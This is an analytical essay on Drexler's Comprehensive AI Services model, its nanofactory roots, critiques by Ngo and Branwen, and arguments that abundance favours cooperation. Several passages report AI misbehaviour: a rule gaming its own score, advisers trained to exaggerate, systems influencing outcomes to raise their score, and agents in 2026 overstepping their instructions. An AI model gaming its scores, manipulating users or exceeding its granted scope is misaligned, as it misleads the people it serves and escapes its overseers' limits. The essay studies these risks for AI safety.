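| Generating and testing | The formal requirements | Candidate designs with scores |
| Library | New designs | An index that later projects can search |
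| Developing the design service | New AI methods and experience from use | A better version of the service |
| Screening and use | Finished designs | Working products and reports on how they perform |

Each part finishes its task when it delivers a result. Drexler observed that no part has the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Even the part that develops the service works on a system other than itself, with a deadline and a budget.

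As with AI research, Drexler thought that giving the whole job to one very capable agent would not simplify it and would keep people from seeing where one stage ended and the next began. Human engineering teams, whose members have general intelligence, divide the work into similar stages. He expected real systems to divide it further, because chips and airframes require very different design methods.

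The table shows what each part is for, but a part might have abilities its job doesn't require. Drexler argued that strong optimisation removes these extra abilities. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, an AI system that spends computing time on anything except its task will lose to one that doesn't. He thought this held when the objective was limited in space, time and scope, and when the scoring penalised resource use and side effects that matter to people. Developers could set the penalty for computing above its market price to eliminate planning that the task doesn't need.

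A task needs a limit on effort as well as on subject. Minsky's machine, which would turn the universe into computers to play perfect chess, has a very narrow subject but no limit on effort. A machine that has to find the best move it can in three minutes on one computer gains nothing by seizing more computers, provided that its developers count the seizure against it.

That proviso is the weak point of Drexler's argument. Optimisation removes only what lowers the score, so the argument works well against idle extras but much less well against shortcuts. EURISKO's parasitic rule, for example, raised its own score by being credited with other rules' discoveries, so stronger optimisation would have favoured it.

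The part that talks to the client raises a different problem. If developers train it to get good results in the world, its score depends on whether the client takes its advice:

*score = chance that the client accepts × value if the client accepts*

Suppose an AI system proposes a design worth 100 to the client, and an honest description would persuade one client in five. The expected score is 20. If exaggeration would persuade four in five, the expected score rises to 80, so the training rewards exaggeration. Drexler proposed scoring advice only by its value if the client accepts it. The honest and exaggerated descriptions then both score 100, and the system gains nothing by manipulating anyone. He also wanted the system to offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences often don't reduce to one number.

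He didn't think this would settle the matter. If developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers will win, and their advice may be the most flattering. He compared this to news that spreads whether or not it is true and to food that sells because it stimulates the appetite.

### Tasks with loose edges

A footbridge is a convenient example because everyone can tell when it is finished, but much useful work has no clear end point. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gave his own essay on Drexler as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He also drew on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide understanding an idea into separate services, or how a service that did the understanding would work with another that did the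 writing.

More generally, he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into a system that could compete with a single agent.

Drexler responded to the problem of imprecise task boundaries by arguing that developers can limit a task without defining it formally. Nobody has defined exactly what it means to translate a sentence, but the developers of translation systems choose examples, a measure of quality and a computing budget, which together determine what the system does. Drexler thought this would hold for many other tasks, including those in medical research. He pointed out that ordinary projects already have limits on their purpose, location, spending and side effects. For example, self-driving software controls particular cars, usually on particular streets.

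This is true of most jobs that people give each other, and few employment contracts formally define the work. But if the examples and scoring set a task's limits, those limits are only as good as the examples and scoring. Drexler gave the worrying example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included supporting its users emotionally and making conversations as long as possible. Each conversation is in a sense a bounded task because it ends, but the effect on a lonely person who talks to the chatbot every night is harder to bound.

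A reviewer of the 2019 report passed on a similar worry in *Book Review*. AI services may naturally be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting more clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving a site's users real value. If so, limiting AI to well-defined tasks could favour clients whose goals are easy to define, often companies seeking more profit.

### Broad knowledge and narrow tasks

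In 2015, Drexler relied mostly on limiting systems' knowledge. In 2019, he argued that people can limit what a system does without limiting its knowledge.

Translation was again his main example. To translate any text as well as a good human translator, a system would need to know about chemistry, sport, history and why people make jokes. Google had trained its translation system on tens of millions of pairs of sentences on all sorts of subjects. One version handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than a model for a single pair, and did nearly as well. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside it whatever language they were in, which suggested that it had learned something about meaning. Yet the system only took in text and put out text, and more knowledge would improve its translations without widening its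 task.

Drexler kept the older idea in the 2019 report, where learning kernels appear near the end as an option for developers who find that their best systems are both opaque and untrustworthy. But for ordinary work he now expected developers to divide knowledge between components in whatever way was efficient, with soft boundaries, rather than keep a component ignorant for safety. He left open how many tasks would resemble translation in this respect.

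This change made his argument fit large language models much better. Such a model learns from an enormous range of text before anyone gives it a particular task, the reverse of the order Drexler proposed in 2015. Developers train the general model first largely because of cost, which *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* illustrates with invented figures. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, companies will automate slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, companies can automate nearly everything quickly once the model exists. A developer who taught each specialist from scratch would pay the large sum each time, unless a distilled learner turned out to learn far more cheaply than present systems do.

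In his comparison with cars and buses, Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, but many people now use one model for both tasks. He could reply that he meant an efficient system, and that a general model costs more to run than a small one that does a single job. For that reason, one critic expects developers to compress models after adapting them, which would resemble the second distillation that Drexler proposed in 2015. The specialized models would still be made from a few general ones, however, and might inherit the same faults.

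In later online discussions, Drexler treated language models as evidence for his claim that knowledge and ambition are separate. These models have rich knowledge and can even imitate agents, but developers initially train them only to predict text, and they don't fit the idea that every intelligent system is a mind with goals. However, developers have since trained many of them further to act as agents.

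But he lost a safeguard when he stopped relying on ignorance. A system that knows no biology can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that knows a great deal of biology could, even if its instructions are to translate a novel, because somebody could change those instructions. In terms of his nanofactories, such a system is a general-purpose factory with a software lock, and in 2015 he had preferred a factory that lacked the tools.

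The tasks have also grown. In the 2015 report, a low-risk system finished its job by delivering an answer. In a later essay on "open agencies", Drexler proposes having AI systems plan and carry out important work under human guidance. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, he describes "agentic" workflows as a way of organising behaviour that is still focused on tasks.

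Many agents do fit that description, but an agent with a task may not keep to it. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, sometimes after treating routine instructions as permission to do much more. An instruction can have a definite end without limiting how an agent gets there. The footbridge system is safer in this respect because its designers decide in advance what each component receives and may return, while an agent with access to a company's network has far more ways to complete its task.

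Drexler would say that such an agent has too much access for its task, and that developers should limit its resources as well as its goal. He insisted that systems with firm limits on time and resources can still excel at engineering design and strategic planning. Developers would then need to know how much time, money and access they can give a system for a hard job before the system becomes dangerous. In 2015 he listed the boundary between a low-risk tool and a high-risk agent among his open questions, and he did not settle that question in 2019.

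## General capability built from specialised components

A service with a limited task can do little by itself, so Drexler had to explain how a collection of such services could do nearly everything people want. He had already faced a similar problem in nanotechnology, where he proposed putting many specialised machines into one factory.

### The nanofactory and the collection of services

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the devices inside a nanofactory would have to be specialised to work efficiently, because each input material has its own chemistry. If a conveyor moves at 10 centimetres a second and carries parts one nanometre apart, 100 million parts pass each point every second. Drexler assumed a hundredth of that rate, a million operations a second, to allow for the rest of the machinery. Although a device this specialised can make almost nothing alone, a factory with enough kinds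 of device can turn many materials into many products.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described general AI in much the same way. Complex services would combine more specialised ones, and some services would coordinate others.

| | Nanofactory | Comprehensive AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Devices that each handle particular molecules | Services that each handle particular tasks |
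| Source of generality | Many kinds of device, directed by a data file | Many kinds of service, including ones that develop new services |
| What passes between parts | Molecules, then larger and larger blocks | Text, images, numbers and plans |
| How a job gets divided | Software translates the design into operations before production starts | Coordinating services divide it, sometimes while the work is going on |
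| What it can't do | Make products that its programming language can't describe | Tasks that no service covers yet |

The two also grow in the same way. In the factory Drexler designed in 1991 and 1992, no device can copy itself, but together the devices can make every component of every device. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that such a factory can expand or duplicate itself indefinitely in a suitable environment. Likewise, no AI service has to improve itself, because development services can improve the others.

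Drexler seems to have left readers to notice the resemblance. None of the forty section headings in *Reframing Superintelligence* mentions nanotechnology, and he introduces the services model by appealing to software engineering, in which programmers define what a component must do separately from how it does it. He returned to the theme in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, which compares AI to brains, computer processors and industrial supply chains.

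In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo saw clear parallels between Drexler's preference for services over a self-improving superintelligence and his earlier preference for atomically precise manufacturing over self-replicating nanomachines. Drexler commented on early drafts of the post, so he has probably seen the comparison. But both designs may come more from a general view of complex systems than from each other. In his 2025 essay, Drexler recommends "The Architecture of Complexity" by the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that complex systems usually consist of parts that themselves consist of smaller parts.

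The parallel is weaker for efficiency, which is a much better argument for specialised parts in a factory than in AI. A machine shaped to handle one molecule will probably get worse at that job if its designer makes it handle ten. Learning doesn't have to work like this. Google's translation system, for example, used one network for many pairs of languages. What a network learns from one task can help it with another, whereas an arm that positions carbon gains nothing from a neighbouring arm that positions nitrogen.

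### How services would handle one broad request

Suppose a maritime museum has photographs of 4,000 pages from old Dutch ships' logs and asks an AI system whether winter storms in the North Sea have become more frequent. In Drexler's model, a coordinating service would take the request and act as the museum's single point of contact, however many other services were involved.

The coordinator might start by asking what the museum counts as a storm. It would then divide the work among services that read the handwriting, translate the Dutch, turn remarks about sails and waves into wind speeds, and work out where each ship was. A statistical service would compare the decades and allow for changes in the ships' routes. Another service would write the answer, and other services would check it for mistakes before the museum saw it.

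The coordinator has to find a suitable service for each part. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as points in one mathematical space, arranged so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. Neural networks already represent words, pictures and products in this way, as lists of numbers. A common measure of closeness between two lists, *a* and *b*, is their cosine similarity:

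*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

Here *a · b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Suppose the museum's handwriting task is at (0.6, 0.8). A service for modern handwriting at (1, 0) scores 0.6, but a service for old archives at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and is chosen. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and with that many, two random lists almost always score close to zero, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to be due to chance.

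By 2018 such searches already worked on a commercial scale. Drexler cited an algorithm that could find 100 close matches among more than ten million points in milliseconds on a single processor. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

Drexler pictured services as tiles that cover the space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. Some tasks will fall into gaps between the tiles. If no service can read seventeenth-century Dutch handwriting, the coordinator can pass the task to a development service, which might take the nearest existing reader and train it on samples. The first use is slow and expensive, but later users benefit. If further training isn't enough, an even slower research service could look for a better network design or training method.

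Combining the results is harder because each service depends on the output of the one before. If five services in a row each handle 95 per cent of log entries correctly, and their mistakes are independent, only about 77 per cent of entries come through without an error. It would help if services also passed on how uncertain their answers are. For example, a smudged word may have two possible readings, and the service that estimates wind speeds could rule out the one that makes no sense at sea.

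### What passes between the services

Soon after Drexler's report came out, researchers at DeepMind drew a simple version of this arrangement in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). Squares represent decisions, and diamonds represent the scores that decision makers try to raise. Ordinary arrows show influence, and dotted arrows show what information a decision maker has. In the diagram of CAIS, each service has its own decisions and scores, and one service's output can be another's input. For example, one service might provide a model of the world, another plan, and another make decisions.

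So the services exchange information but do not share a score. This matters because a service may have an incentive to influence anything that affects its own score. Elsewhere in the paper, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts share prices. If traders trust it enough, its prediction that a company's shares will be worthless can bankrupt the company, and the system then gets a perfect score for accuracy.

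The museum's handwriting reader could go wrong in a similar way. If its developers score it against expert transcripts, influencing the later stages doesn't raise its score. But if they score it by how much museums like the finished report, its transcript affects its score by changing the statistics that go into the report. Training could then reward it for finding storms that make the report more exciting.

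Engineers often train several stages together on the final result. This end-to-end training creates just this kind of connection and often produces better systems than training each stage separately, so developers who keep the scores apart for safety may have to accept worse results.

Everitt and colleagues noted that although CAIS can be seen as a collection of agents, the whole system does not fit naturally into their agent-centred diagrams. Drexler agreed, but he did not think this guaranteed safety. He warned that services might start to behave like an agent when people connected them, and called for more research on how to prevent this.

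### The case for one general agent

Ngo thought that developers could build something better than a collection of services. His starting point was that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals who learned by dealing with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. Many researchers in 2019 expected to reach superhuman AI in a similar way, by training agents in simulated worlds.

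He also pointed out that people use largely the same mental abilities for most of what they do. A historian reading the ships' logs often needs knowledge of Dutch, sailing, weather and the habits of bored officers to understand a single line. If twenty services all need this sort of understanding, building it into each one separately is wasteful.

Ngo did not object to AI with parts, but he doubted that people should choose the parts' jobs or even be able to understand them. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so he expected systems that learned their own divisions to outperform systems with human-designed ones. End-to-end training was already outperforming other methods on fairly simple tasks. Ngo added that if Drexler dropped the requirement that each service perform a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of services could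 be as dangerous as any other agent.

Gwern Branwen had made a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised). He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work as a tool that calculates and displays options, as Google Maps does with routes, and leaves people to act on them. Branwen replied that users mostly want results rather than advice, and that people slow down or spoil the work of a good enough machine. His example was "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, in his account, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Players now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

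Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. For instance, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan requires. He added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better when action helps. The proof assumes, as he says, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent could do by acting badly.

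Together these arguments make a strong case for general agents, which could use the same knowledge for every task, find their own way of dividing the work, and seek out whatever information they lacked. Ngo expected such agents to eventually overtake services because they would be organised more efficiently and try harder to improve themselves. He didn't think the world could rely on governments to stop people from building them.

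### How well the replies work

Drexler accepted that somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, but he denied that such an agent would be simpler or more useful than services. He argued that if a task naturally has several parts, a single system that performs it must have a similar structure inside, where people can't inspect it.

Drexler's best evidence came from a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The networks all had the same design at first but specialised in different aspects of language during training. This let the researchers increase the capacity of their models about a thousandfold.

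This shows that dividing the work can be very efficient, but it supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. Nobody chose the networks' odd specialities, which emerged inside one system that developers trained as a whole. Drexler wanted components that people could test separately and reuse elsewhere, which would be difficult with networks like these.

He also argued that no general agent could offer a service beyond the scope of CAIS, because a comprehensive collection includes every useful service, and some services are agents. This is true by definition, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about cost. If one model can do a thousand jobs more cheaply than a thousand separate services can, customers will buy the model.

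Branwen's essay weakens Drexler's model less than Karnofsky's, because Drexler never asked AI systems to stop acting. Drexler and Branwen cited some of the same research for different purposes, including work on attention mechanisms, which let a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Branwen used attention as an example of a system that benefits from making choices, while Drexler saw it as a way for a network to send work to the right internal service. Both could be right, but attention doesn't help to answer the unresolved question of whether a system that makes better and better choices also needs lasting goals of its own.

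Drexler made a stronger argument that separate AI services could check one another's work, much as engineers ask independent teams for rival proposals or ask one team to attack another's work. If each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, two independent reviewers will both miss only one in a hundred, but two with identical blind spots will still miss one in ten. Drexler noted that, on the usual view of superintelligent agents, several of them would reason too similarly to provide this protection. His argument gives a cautious developer a good reason to use different systems, though a developer in a hurry may decide not to pay for them.

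Ngo thought that safety researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first. In his example, which used invented figures, reducing a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while reducing a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

### What language models changed

When Drexler and Ngo wrote in January 2019, neither had seen a language model do many unrelated jobs well. Drexler expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system generalise across all of human knowledge, and even found it "difficult to imagine" what that could mean. Four years later, people were using a single model to translate, summarise, write software and answer medical questions.

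This was the clearest mistake in his report, and he acknowledged it in his 2023 reappraisal. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many of them. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex than services, though he did not think they had refuted it. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than services.

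In 2023, Drexler kept his model by adding that general ability makes it easier to specialise. Developers can train a general AI model further on one kind of work, or tell it what role to play. The amendment is sensible, but it changes a good deal, because in 2019 he had explained how to get general ability from specialised parts, and now he was explaining the reverse.

Ngo turned out to be closer to right about shared abilities, since one model proved to be a very efficient basis for many tasks. But general ability did not arrive in the way he thought most likely. He had suggested that deep learning might imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason generally, and that strong general AI would come from agents with open-ended goals. Instead, language models got much of their breadth from predicting text, before developers trained them to act.

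The change also affected Drexler's argument about independent checks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that only a few companies will be able to afford the best general models, and that a company a hundredfold behind the leader will have practically no customers. Most specialised systems will then be built from a few base models. If the museum's translator and its critic share a base model, they may misread the same phrase. In his reappraisal, Drexler replied that developers can make related models differ by training them further and giving them different instructions, and that they don't have to let the models communicate or remember earlier work. These measures would make it harder for the models to conspire, but wouldn't necessarily remove a shared misunderstanding.

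### Roles and orchestrators

Drexler rebuilt his model around language models in two further essays from 2023. In a "role architecture", AI systems play different roles in solving a problem, and a language model can switch roles easily. For the museum, one copy could translate a log while another, with different instructions, acted as a sceptical historian. An "open agency" is a larger organisation of this kind that combines the work of AI systems with human guidance to carry out complicated and important tasks. Its lines of delegation are fairly stable, whereas each request in the 2019 task space could take a new route.

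By 2025 he was predicting that specialised models would become more important again, under the direction of general ones. He supported this in *Orchestrating Intelligence* with a calculation of training costs. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the amount of training text, *D*. To get the best results, developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so the cost rises with the square of the model's size:

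*training cost ∝ N × D ∝ N²*

A model one-tenth the size therefore costs about one-hundredth as much to train. A developer could train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each, for the price of one with 500 billion. The 100 models together would have ten times as many parameters as the large one, and each would do about ten times as much work per dollar.

The arithmetic is correct, but it overstates the advantage of specialists. Models for cardiology and for old shipping records both have to understand language and ordinary reasoning before they can learn much about their subjects. A hundred models would store this common knowledge a hundred times. If it took up 40 billion of each model's 50 billion parameters, the set could hold about one trillion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, which is twice as much as the large model holds rather than ten times.

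In Drexler's account, building a specialised model takes human work as well as computing, because somebody has to choose the speciality, collect the data and judge the results. Hospitals and engineering departments have the knowledge to do this but seldom know how to train models, while AI companies can train models but seldom have that knowledge. He thought this explained why companies had found it easier to build larger general models, and he expected AI assistants to make specialised ones much easier to create.

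His main example was Biomni, a system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni fits his description of a general model that coordinates specialists, although only some of the specialists use AI. He also claimed that the technology industry was already reorganising in this way, but his evidence for this was weaker, a footnote in which one AI system summarised another's report. Drexler had not checked the footnote, and he told readers not to cite its details as facts.

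In Drexler's 2025 account, generality is itself a specialised role, filled by a large model that interprets requests, keeps track of context and selects which specialised components to consult. It needs to know what to ask them more than it needs to know the answers, so developers could deliberately limit its knowledge. Drexler also saw a danger in this, because a model with few other abilities could still direct enormous AI resources. Ngo had worried about a similar overseer in 2019.

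### Agent teams in 2026

By 2026 the most capable AI systems were general models that companies ran as agents, alone or in large teams. A large team superficially resembles the organisation Drexler had in mind, because many systems share one job.

Suppose such a team has to turn a long mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. People choose the theorem and direct the work, each agent works on some of the intermediate results, and a program called a proof checker checks whether each step is valid.

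Much of this would fit what Drexler described. The project has a definite end, people stay in charge of it, the proof checker is highly specialised, and no agent has to rewrite itself to speed up the work.

The checker would also make the results much easier to combine. If the proof has 1,000 intermediate results and agents get each one right 95 per cent of the time, they would almost never produce a correct proof without checking. With a checker that rejects every bad step, agents can try again, and each result takes about 1.05 attempts on average. The National Research Council made a similar point about molecular machinery in 2006, concluding that a practical factory needs a way to prevent or remove defects.

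Most work has no such checker. A proof also divides into exact statements, so someone working on one part can rely on another without knowing its proof. The museum's question about storms doesn't divide so neatly, and neither does Ngo's example of understanding someone else's ideas. Mathematics is therefore a favourable case for a team of agents, and success there would be much weaker evidence about tasks that people would struggle to divide.

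The members of these teams are also very different from the services Drexler described in 2019. He expected most components to be specialised because of how developers had built or trained them. In 2026, a team's agents typically run on a general model, and an agent's speciality may be only the part of the project it has been given. The same model could work on the museum's logs the next day. Each agent also plans its own work and decides what to try next, as Branwen had expected.

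In this respect the teams resemble the assemblers of *Engines of Creation* more than a nanofactory. Drexler had imagined vast numbers of identical, programmable machines that could build almost anything given the right instructions, and he later replaced them with fixed devices that each did one job. A company that runs a team of agents on one general model is closer to Drexler's earlier design, since it uses many copies of one programmable system. The comparison is limited because assemblers would have copied themselves from raw material, while agents run on computers that people own and can switch off.

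## Abundance as a reason to cooperate

A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory. Drexler argued that if machines can multiply the means of production that quickly, governments will have much less to fight over. He developed this argument about molecular manufacturing and later applied it to AI.

### How fast nanofactories could multiply

Drexler estimated for Open Philanthropy that a metre-wide nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), assuming each small device performed a million operations a second. A rough check suggests this is plausible. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide, about the size of one such device, contains about 176 million atoms. If the device placed one atom per operation, it would handle its own weight in atoms in about three minutes and nearly six times its weight in 17 minutes, leaving some capacity for the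 rest of the factory.

If every nanofactory made another in 17 minutes, ten rounds would take less than three hours and multiply their number about a thousandfold. A shortage of energy would stop this growth much sooner. Drexler thought production would need perhaps five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy, roughly as much as making metal from ore. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules of electricity. If a one-tonne nanofactory needed the same amount per kilogram, building a copy in 17 minutes would take about 50 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. In practice, the factories could multiply only as fast as people could build power stations or solar panels for them. Having a thousand times as many factories also would not give anyone a thousand times as much land.

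### From cheap goods to fewer wars

According to the University of Groningen (2013), Drexler took his inspiration from *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's warning of a looming resource crisis. He wanted to escape the crisis by making resources practically unlimited.

Drexler's early books presented abundance as something people might enjoy if they avoided war, but not yet as a reason to avoid it. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Minsky wrote that people could direct the new technologies towards wealth or poverty, and peace or war. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the follow-up to *Engines*, likewise describes both weapons as destructive as a nuclear war and a stable peace with unprecedented wealth. In one of the chapter's scenarios, Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, and Europe and the United States race to catch up. Hopes for the technology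 help start the race, and the military strategists who study it are left shaken.

By 2011 Drexler was connecting abundance with cooperation. At an Oxford lecture that year, he asked the audience to consider whether the century would bring scarcity and conflict or something radically different (Foresight Institute's *Lecture by Eric Drexler at Oxford on physical law and the future*). Two years later, in *Radical Abundance*, he described desktop or garage-sized factories that would need less fuel, land and energy than present industry and its supply chains. In January 2014 he asked another Oxford audience to imagine a world that was really good at making things, cleanly and cheaply, on a global scale (Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014)).

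He made the political case more fully in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013), a report written with Dennis Pamlin, who had worked on sustainability at the conservation group WWF. The report began with official statements that competition for resources was becoming dangerous. The US Department of Defense had written in 2009 that China's need for metals and fossil fuels increasingly shaped its strategy. A Chinese white paper reported that struggles over strategic resources had intensified, but also that countries' common security interests had grown.

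APM would relieve this pressure. Lighter vehicles and better insulation would reduce the demand for energy, and cheap solar power would supply the rest, partly by making fuel. Materials made from carbon, silicon and aluminium would replace scarcer metals in most uses. Where a rare element was still necessary, small amounts would be enough. Drexler and Pamlin calculated that a gram of platinum, working as a catalyst at a million cycles a second, could make about ten million tons of product a year.

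They also argued that rival programmes would be dangerous. APM would change the cost, power and size of weapons by factors of tens to millions, so generals could badly misjudge what either side could do. The prospect "strongly favors cooperation in key areas", because there would be less to win by fighting and more uncertainty about the result.

Drexler went further in 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that governments planning to use APM in the conflicts they already expected would be preparing for conflicts that APM itself would make obsolete. He said they should first ask how APM would change their national interests.

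The official statements show that governments worried about resources in 2008 and 2009, but they don't show how many wars abundance would prevent. Drexler later acknowledged that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have become causes of war in their own right, and that the effects of resource competition would persist even if the competition vanished.

### Paretotopian goal alignment

Drexler gave the argument its present form in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and wrote it up in a 2024 essay with the same title. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is Pareto-preferred if at least one party gains and nobody loses, and a "Paretotopian" future is one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

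He starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed quantity of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows from 1 to 1.5, both can gain, but greed is still a serious threat. A party that takes 90 per cent leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of the 0.5 it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with a tenth has 100, or 200 times what it started with. That party breaks even if the total grows fivefold.

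Drexler also assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He concludes that after enormous growth, the difference between getting half and 90 per cent of the resources will look small.

The formula doesn't support this by itself. If the total grows by a factor *G*, the extra value of taking 90 per cent is

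*ln(0.9G) − ln(0.5G) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59*

and *G* cancels out. The temptation is exactly as large after growth as before. Drexler concedes this in a footnote, where he answers that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a vast windfall. That seems true of individuals, though it means giving up the simple logarithm.

He adds that decision-makers must see the growth as a single large step. If it comes in small steps, they can quarrel over each one. At 3.5 per cent a year, his figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, far longer than any government plans for.

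The argument still holds because trying to take nearly everything is risky. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that "greed brings risk", because a party that tries this will provoke resistance and may lose its share of the growth as well.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Drexler. Two parties each hold half of the total resources, set at 1, and value them logarithmically. One party can share peacefully or try to seize 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, that party ends up with 10 per cent of today's total.

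Without growth, the three possible results have these values:

- sharing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- success: ln 0.9 = −0.11
- failure: ln 0.1 = −2.30

Success is worth 0.59 more than sharing, and failure is worth 2.20 less than success. If *p* is the chance of failure, the attempt is worth −0.11 − 2.20*p* on average. This is better than the −0.69 from sharing only if *p* is less than 0.59 ÷ 2.20, or about 27 per cent.

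If peace would instead bring hundredfold growth, sharing is worth ln 50 = 3.91 and a successful seizure ln 90 = 4.50, so success still adds 0.59. But a failed attempt destroys the growth and leaves the aggressor at −2.30, which is 6.80 below success. The attempt is worthwhile only if the probability of failure, *p*, is less than 0.59 ÷ 6.80, or about 9 per cent.

| Growth if the parties share | The attempt pays if the chance of failure is below |
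|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Tenfold | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 9% |
| Thousandfold | 6% |

The first tenfold increase provides most of the reason to cooperate, so Drexler's argument would still have considerable force with much less than the thousandfold increase he usually describes.

This argument assumes that failed aggression would destroy the growth. If a failed aggressor still got a tenth of the enlarged total, the limit would go back to 27 per cent, however large the growth was. The assumption is fair for war between nuclear powers, but weaker for a company or government that gains control gradually without a fight.

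### Rank and power

Some things people compete for don't grow with output. Only one country can be the strongest, and only one can rule a disputed island.

Drexler argues that growth can make everyone rich without changing who is richer than whom. In the 2018 talk he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poor had only orbital spacecraft, and said that he was serious. This would satisfy people who want a better life and don't mind who is ahead of them, but it offers nothing to a government that wants to be first. A party that cares only about its share of the total faces the 27 per cent limit however much the economy grows.

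In the 2024 essay, Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also expects some wants to be satisfied, which would make further gains less attractive. Hanson had already doubted this in his critique of *Radical Abundance*.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued in the 1990s, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, that growth could also create new disputes. Molecular manufacturing would let countries exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space on a large scale, and he thought disagreement over who owned these resources could divide even friendly democracies. Countries would also make most goods at home from local materials, so they would lose the shared interest in peace that trade gives them. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, applied the same worry to China, which then relied on more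 than $40 billion of foreign investment a year. If foreigners stopped buying China's goods, the economic turmoil there could lead to violence.

These objections concern the period of change more than the final state. Drexler's diagrams compare today's holdings with those after the growth, and show each country as a single party with a single interest. But a country can become much richer while millions of its people lose their jobs, and Gubrud expected demagogues to exploit that.

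### The advantage of moving first

Gubrud's main objection was military. He thought nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate that self-expanding factories would upset. Each side could enlarge its forces enormously at little cost, so each would want to start first. At Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, a one-hour head start would give one side about twelve times as many factories, if it had the energy to build and run them. Gubrud applied the argument to any military production fully automated by AI, so it also covers Drexler's later version.

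The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a party which chooses to share has a one-in-five chance of being attacked and left with a tenth of today's total. With hundredfold growth, sharing is now worth

*0.8 × 3.91 + 0.2 × (−2.30) = 2.67*

and a successful seizure is worth 1.83 more than that. Attacking first pays if the chance of failure is below 1.83 ÷ 6.80, which is again about 27 per cent. Growth still helps, since the same fear without any growth would put the limit at about 41 per cent. But further growth can't push the limit below 20 per cent, the chance of being attacked. Beyond a certain point, more abundance does almost nothing for two parties who are afraid of each other.

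Drexler accepts the general point, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance addresses motivation but not security. In most of his strategy essays from 2024 and 2025, he looks for ways to provide that security.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no government can be confident of winning. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power than anyone expected, and some researchers work in secret. Spies may already have taken what a government believes it alone possesses. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation discovered in 2023 that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Applied to the example, this means a government can't know that its chance of failure is below 9 per cent. OpenAI found some support for this premise in interviews with senior national security leaders, who described deep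 uncertainty about what AI will be able to do.

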